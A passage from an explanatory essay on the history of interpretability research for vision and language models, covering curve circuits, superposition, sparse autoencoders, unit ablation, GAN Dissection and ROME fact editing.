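Each curve neuron, for example, takes input from simpler curve detectors in the layer below through a 5 by 5 grid of weights. When the earlier and later detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one fires at successive points along an arc. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points, so they suppress the response.

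*Zoom In* also describes a circuit for dogs' heads that spans four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left and the other detects heads facing right. The two inhibit each other, then both feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The team had thought training might produce a cruder solution, such as a neuron that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

Researchers can test a claim about a circuit, and find it wrong, by changing the weights and seeing whether the network behaves as predicted. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. He also wrote a short program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, using only the team's explanation of how curve detection works. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that these artificial neurons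 responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations approximately as the trained ones do, but worked less well with varied colours and textures. The team's explanation is therefore enough to produce curve detection, but it may be incomplete, and the team says it doesn't know what many of the smaller weights in the original network are for.

Voss and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had previously mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. The CAM paper had already used weights to connect units to classes, but only in the last layer. The Circuits team extended the idea to layers whose outputs have no ready-made names, which is much harder because someone has to identify the neurons at both ends of each weight.

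There is a second similarity in how the team explained a neuron's response to a particular photograph. They multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight, which gives that activation's contribution to the curve neuron. CAM uses the same kind of product. The curve neuron adds the products up over positions as well as units:

curve neuron = the sum, over all positions, of w₁(x, y)f₁(x, y) + w₂(x, y)f₂(x, y) + … (plus a constant)

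In CAM a unit has one weight per class, whereas in the curve circuit its weight also depends on position. Both methods multiply each unit's activation by its weight, but they use the results differently. Suppose two earlier units have activations of 3 and 2 at some position, with weights of 2 and −1. Their contributions are 6 and −2. CAM adds them and shows 4. The Circuits team kept them separate, took the absolute values 6 and 2, and used feature visualisation to draw what that mixture of units responds to. The resulting image shows what inhibited the neuron as well as what excited it. This method is less exact than CAM because InceptionV1 has a small intermediate layer between these neurons, and the calculation ignores the step there that sets negative values to zero.

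This resemblance is not evidence of influence. Neither *Zoom In* nor *Visualizing Weights* cites the CAM paper, and anyone who breaks a weighted sum into parts will get the same products.

### Is a single neuron the right unit of study?

Both research programmes started with single neurons, and both had to defend that choice. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that random combinations of units looked as meaningful as the units themselves. If that were true, a "lamp unit" would not be special, because almost any direction in the layer would match something nameable. On MIT CSAIL's project page for Network Dissection, the team asks whether interpretable units reflect "a special alignment of feature space" or are an illusion.

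Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer. At each position in an image, the top convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes produces 256 numbers, one per unit. The team multiplied this list by a random rotation matrix Q to get 256 new numbers, each a weighted combination of all the old ones:

new unit i = Qᵢ₁f₁ + Qᵢ₂f₂ + … + Qᵢ₂₅₆f₂₅₆

A rotation loses no information, because the next layer could reverse it. If a layer has only two units, one for lamps and one for beds, rotating them by 45 degrees gives one new unit that responds to both lamps and beds and another that responds to beds but is suppressed by lamps. The original values can be recovered from the two new ones, but neither new unit is easy to name.

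They then ran Network Dissection on the rotated layer and found detectors for 80% fewer concepts than in the original. When they rotated the layer only partway, larger rotations left fewer concepts with a detector. So a network's own units are more interpretable than random directions, and a layer can be just as useful for classification without being interpretable unit by unit. This is probably because the network sets negative values to zero separately for each unit, which can lead training to treat the units' directions differently from others.

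The result doesn't show that single units are the best directions to study. A random direction is a weak comparison because it mixes all 256 units, with a typical weight of only 1/16 each. A carefully chosen direction might be clearer than any unit. The test also counts only concepts in Broden and keeps only the best label for each unit, so a unit that responds to two unrelated things can still count as a detector for one of them.

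InceptionV1 has polysemantic units of this kind. One neuron responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle shared property. Neuroscientists describe a similar difficulty in brains as mixed selectivity. Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to reading weights, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. In his 2020 lecture, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers.

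*Zoom In* offers an explanation for some of this mixing. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no equally clean car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which the team calls superposition. The team thinks this saves neurons for other purposes. The mixing can't be due to a failure to tell cars from dogs, because the network already had a clean car detector in the earlier layer.

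A later layer could still tell the two apart. Suppose four neurons each detect a different feature of dogs, and a car activates all four at a strength of 1. A later neuron that averages them gets 1 for a car but only 0.25 for a picture with one of the dog features, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. This works as long as pictures rarely contain several of those dog features at once. A layer of n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, though with some interference between them.

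Superposition is compatible with the rotation test. Some features may line up with single units, and a random rotation would destroy that alignment. Other features may be spread across many units, with no single unit detecting them before or after the rotation. Zhou and his co-authors raised a similar possibility in 2014, when they suggested that units that didn't detect objects might belong to a second code. In his lecture, Olah asked whether some features go unseen because they are always small parts of many neurons.

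### Searching for better directions

Sparse autoencoders are a way to look for such features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each a is the non-negative strength of the corresponding feature. Training usually minimises the approximation error plus a penalty proportional to a₁ + a₂ + …, which pushes most of the strengths to zero.

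In the example with cars and dogs, a car produces the activity (1, 1, 1, 1). With one direction per neuron, the autoencoder needs four features of strength 1, for a total of 4. With a separate car direction of (½, ½, ½, ½), it needs one feature of strength 2. The penalty is half as large, so training favours a separate direction for cars if they are common enough in the data. This doesn't require a list of concepts, but someone still has to work out afterwards what each direction means.

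*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the network that the Circuits team had studied. *Zoom In* says that the curve neurons together cover every orientation, but the team's more detailed measurements showed two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations at once partly filled these gaps. The sparse autoencoders revealed curve detectors in the gaps that nobody had seen by looking at individual neurons. They also split some polysemantic neurons into features with a more uniform meaning.

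The finding is a good answer to Olah's question, at least for this network's early layers. Even in the family of neurons that the team had examined most closely, some features were not single neurons. This is consistent with Bau and colleagues' finding that units are more interpretable than random directions, because the autoencoder's directions are chosen for sparsity, not at random. Such directions can reveal features that the units miss, but sparsity can't establish that the network uses a given direction. To test that, researchers still have to change the feature and see what happens, as the Circuits team did with its head detectors.

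*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* describes the Circuits thread as the original project of mechanistic interpretability. By that account, Zhou's detectors are background that the thread cites, and they influenced sparse autoencoder research indirectly. Zhou, Bau and their co-authors moved from units to directions in 2018, but they used human labels to find a direction for each concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels.

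More recent work has moved beyond convolutional networks. In 2025 researchers used sparse autoencoders to analyse features across all layers of several vision transformers. They focused on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and replaced the full computation with a simpler model made of interpretable features. A person could use this model to find the features behind spurious correlations in ImageNet classifiers, then edit those features so that the network relied less on the correlations.

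## David Bau's continuation: from labelling units to changing them

A label describes what a unit responds to, but the network may not use the unit for anything. A scene network could contain a bed detector and still recognise bedrooms by other means. The label "bed" would then be accurate but explain very little. Researchers can test whether a unit matters by ablation, which means switching the unit off, usually by setting its output to zero, and seeing what changes. David Bau built much of his later research on tests like this, at first with Zhou and then without him.

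### Do selective units matter?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran ablations on three networks at DeepMind, and the results were awkward for anyone who studies single units. They first scored each unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (average on its top class − average on other classes) / (sum of the two averages)

A unit that averages 3 on one class and 1 on the rest has a selectivity of 0.5, and a unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1. If a network relied mostly on selective units, removing them should do the most damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In an ImageNet network, removing selective units did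 no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods based on analysing them could mislead. They list Zhou's 2014 paper among the studies that drew attention to such units.

Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba replied within three months with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), which measured how removing a unit affected accuracy on each class. Removing a bed unit from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. Such losses barely show in overall accuracy because a 50-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.14 points. For more than half of the units in the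 last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will lose a few points by chance. To control for this, the team rotated the layer at random, as in the Network Dissection experiment, and removed one rotated direction at a time. The worst-hit classes lost less than when the team removed real units. When the team removed the ten units whose removal hurt a class most, that class lost more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference.

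The team also used Network Dissection's scores to train a simple classifier. It predicted, from a unit's overlap with each concept, which class's accuracy would fall most if the unit were removed. On two networks that the classifier had not seen, it was right for 38.7% of units, far above chance. Class selectivity predicted this about equally well, at 38.1%.

The reply refutes the suggestion that selective units aren't worth studying, but it confirms the original finding that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy. How much a single unit matters also depends on training. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, randomly silencing half of the last convolutional layer's units at each step, single units became much less important to any class, and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable ones. The network lost only about 2 points of accuracy.

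Morcos and colleagues had also noted that they measured selectivity for classes and not for features, which left their conclusion open to dispute. A lamp detector fires in bedrooms, living rooms and hotel rooms, so its class selectivity may be low even if it responds only to lamps. Other groups' results were mixed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes and some not at all. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) used a measure that needs no class labels and also concluded, like Morcos and colleagues, that interpretable units aren't critical to generalisation.

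### Switching objects off and on

The effect of an ablation in an image-generating network is visible in the images it produces. A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second network that learns to tell these images from real photographs. The generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generators that produce images of kitchens, churches, conference rooms and other scenes. Zhou was one of its seven authors.

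Network Dissection relied on images that people had labelled, but newly generated images have no labels. The team therefore labelled them with a segmentation model, a network that assigns each pixel to an object or material. Zhou had co-written the papers that introduced this model and its training data. The team then scored units by IoU, much as in 2017. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of different shapes, colours and materials, with an IoU of 0.34.

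A high IoU shows only that the unit is active where a table appears. To test whether units cause an object to appear, the team forced sets of them to zero, or to a fixed high value, and measured how much of the object disappeared or appeared. Objects usually depend on several units, and there are far too many sets of 20 among 512 units to try them all. So the team gave each unit an intervention strength between 0 and 1. They adjusted all the strengths together to maximise the effect on the object, with a penalty that kept most of them low, and chose the units with the highest strengths.

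Switching off a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, depending on which units were chosen. Tables and chairs shrank but rarely disappeared, and windows were hard to remove from bedrooms. The team suggests that the generator has learned that some objects are optional and others help define the scene. Switching on the same 20 door units added doors of a suitable size and style to buildings, especially where there was already a window, but not to the sky or trees. Later layers can evidently cancel the change, so a unit's effect depends on what surrounds it in the image.

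The most practical result was a way to reduce flaws in generated images. In about ten minutes, a person could look through the top images for 512 units and pick out 20 units associated with visible artefacts. Switching these off improved a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Labelling by hand helped here because the segmentation model had no label for artefacts.

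### The "ski resort" experiment

Bau, Zhu and colleagues, again including Zhou, combined the labelling and the interventions in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (*PNAS*, 2020). They mainly studied VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, which the creators of Places had trained on 365 kinds of scene. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These figures count concepts, and several of the layer's 512 units can match the same concept.

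The labels are approximate, since the segmentation model had a mean IoU of only 23.4% for objects. An independent check gave stronger evidence for one unit's label. The unit's IoU with aeroplanes in scenes was only 9.0%, but thresholding its peak activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

To find which units the network relies on to recognise a ski resort, the team removed each of the 512 units in turn and ranked them by how much accuracy fell. They ranked the units on training images and ran the final tests on held-out ones. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table's middle column gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, in a balanced test where chance is 50%. The last column gives accuracy at choosing among all 365 classes, where chance is 0.27%.

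| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last row is a control for the number of units removed. Removing 492 units lowered the ski-resort score by only 3.7 points, less than removing the 20 most important did, although the network could then barely recognise anything else. The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

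This is strong evidence that a few units carry most of the information about each class. It is weaker evidence that the units' labels are accurate, because the team chose the units by how much removing them reduced accuracy and looked at their labels afterwards. It is reasonable to infer that the network recognises ski resorts partly by their snow, but the ablation would have given the same result if the "snow" unit responded to any bright, smooth surface. The team did report, however, that units important to many classes tend to match concepts best.

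A test on a church generator depended more directly on the labels. Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, which cut the area of trees by 53.3%. The generator filled the gaps with the walls and windows behind the trees. Here the Network Dissection score alone was enough to find units with a causal effect.

The project page for *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) lists Network Dissection and GAN Dissection as the work on which the study builds. By this account, Network Dissection (2017) contributed the labelling of units, GAN Dissection added the segmentation model and the interventions, and the 2020 paper applied both to classifiers and generators. The influence of Zhou's early work on this research is therefore well documented through shared authors, a reused method and a written acknowledgement.

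### A layer as a memory

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed a generator's weights to make it put trees on top of towers. Switching off a unit can remove an object, but it can't easily make this kind of change. Zhou was not an author. The paper uses an idea from the 1970s, when James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen described how a grid of weights can act as a memory.

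In a generator's layer, the list of activations at one position is the key, k. Multiplying it by the layer's weights, W, gives the value, v, a small pattern of activations that later layers turn into part of the image:

v = Wk

Similar keys occur at similar places in different images, so a key might stand for "top of a tower" and its value for the shape of a spire. To change the rule, one picks a new value v\* for the key k\* and looks for weights that produce it while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

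Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, with weights of 3 and 5. The key (1, 1) gives 8, and the goal is 18. Adding 5 to both weights would work, but the key (0, 1) would then jump from 5 to 10. This is a bad trade if the second input is very active in other images. The paper's solution makes the change proportional to

d = C⁻¹k\*

where C records how active the inputs usually are and how they vary together. If the average squared activations are 1 and 9, and the two inputs are unrelated, then d is (1, 1/9). Adding 9 times d gives weights of 12 and 6. The key (1, 1) still gives 18, but (0, 1) now moves only from 5 to 6. In a real layer with many outputs, the weights for each output change by their own multiple of the same d, which mathematicians call a rank-one change. Real layers also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, so the team found these multiples by gradual adjustment.

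A user makes such an edit by copying part of one generated image, pasting it into another and marking a few similar places where the rule should apply. After someone pasted a hat onto one horse, the generator put hats on horses in new images. When the team replaced domes with spires, their method correctly changed 92% of dome pixels, while retraining all the weights correctly changed 41% and altered the rest of the image much more.

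The paper also compares its method with GAN Dissection. Out of 1,000 generated church images, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Zeroing 30 units left 6 of the bottom watermarks, and zeroing 60 left 4 but began to distort the buildings. The rank-one edit left none. However, its target was an image from which zeroing 30 units had already removed the watermark, so the edit generalised an example made with the older method. The edit itself no longer needs a label or a single unit, because the key is a direction that can involve every unit in the layer.

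### Changing a fact in a language model

Bau then applied the same mathematics to text. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues asked where a language model stores a fact such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. Meng and Bau contributed equally. They studied transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which works on each token separately.

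Their method for locating a fact, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers save all its internal activations.
2. They add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore the saved activations at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, those activations carried information that the answer needs.

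The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring only the layer 15 activations at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feedforward parts had a larger effect than attention (6.6 points against 1.6). The team inferred that feedforward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its full name.

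Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, tests this idea by changing one such lookup. The key is the activity inside the feedforward part at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. To find the value, Meng and colleagues search for an output that makes the model predict "Paris" but barely changes how it completes "Space Needle is a". They then insert the pair with the formula used for the image generator, which they credit to the 2020 paper. This step is simpler here because the part of the layer they edit only multiplies and adds.

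On a test set of false statements, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer for 100% of the statements and 96.4% of their paraphrases. For related subjects that should not have changed, it still preferred the correct answer 75.4% of the time, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Ordinary retraining of one layer also reached 100% on the edited statements, but only 40.4% on related subjects. A statement and its reverse need separate edits, so an edit changes less than a real change of belief would. A LessWrong post, *But is it really in Rome?*, warns that the intervention is more finicky than readers may assume.

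*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), also by Meng, Bau and others, extends ROME to insert many facts at once across several layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, a language model with a different design from the transformer.

ROME keeps little of Network Dissection's procedure and has no concept list, IoU or labelled units. The documented links between the two are Bau himself and the 2020 memory paper. ROME does continue the approach of locating something and then intervening to test it, but Meng and colleagues also name a separate source for causal tracing, Jesse Vig and colleagues' use of causal mediation analysis on language models.

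### Does tracing show where to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer where tracing locates a fact is the best place to change it. For 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there more strongly.

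ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there may be little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding held for other editing methods and measures of success. The team also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noisy prompt, a task that closely resembles tracing. Even then, tracing explained at most about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

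The ROME paper had already supplied part of an answer. In it, Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle feedforward layers could store any fact equally well, in which case an edit at one layer might override what another contributes. Hase and colleagues, who thank Meng and Bau for helpful discussions, similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They also accept that tracing showed the subject's last token to be important. However, tracing is not a sound way to choose which layer to edit, and a successful edit does not confirm where the fact was stored.

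Hase and colleagues list the *PNAS* study among those for which this may matter. Its ablations are less vulnerable to the problem than ROME's edits because they removed what was already in the network instead of writing in something new, and because the study compared every unit in the layer. However, the study did not rule out that units in other layers matter as much.

### Sparse features and shared tools

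By 2022 Bau had moved to Northeastern University. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Samuel Marks, Bau and colleagues replaced units with features, the directions that sparse autoencoders find in language models. They estimated how much each feature affects a particular output, and how much of that effect passes through later features, then built a circuit from the important ones. In one application, a classifier meant to identify people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on gender. People inspected the features in its circuit and switched off those they judged to concern gender, which reduced this reliance. GAN Dissection had removed artefacts in much the same way, with a person identifying the unwanted units and then ablating them.

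Experiments like these need access to a model's internal activations, which commercial chat services don't provide, and large models need more hardware than most university groups have. Bau's group helped build NNsight, a programming library for reading and changing activations while a model runs. It also helped build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which hosts large open models on shared computers so that researchers can run NNsight experiments on them remotely.
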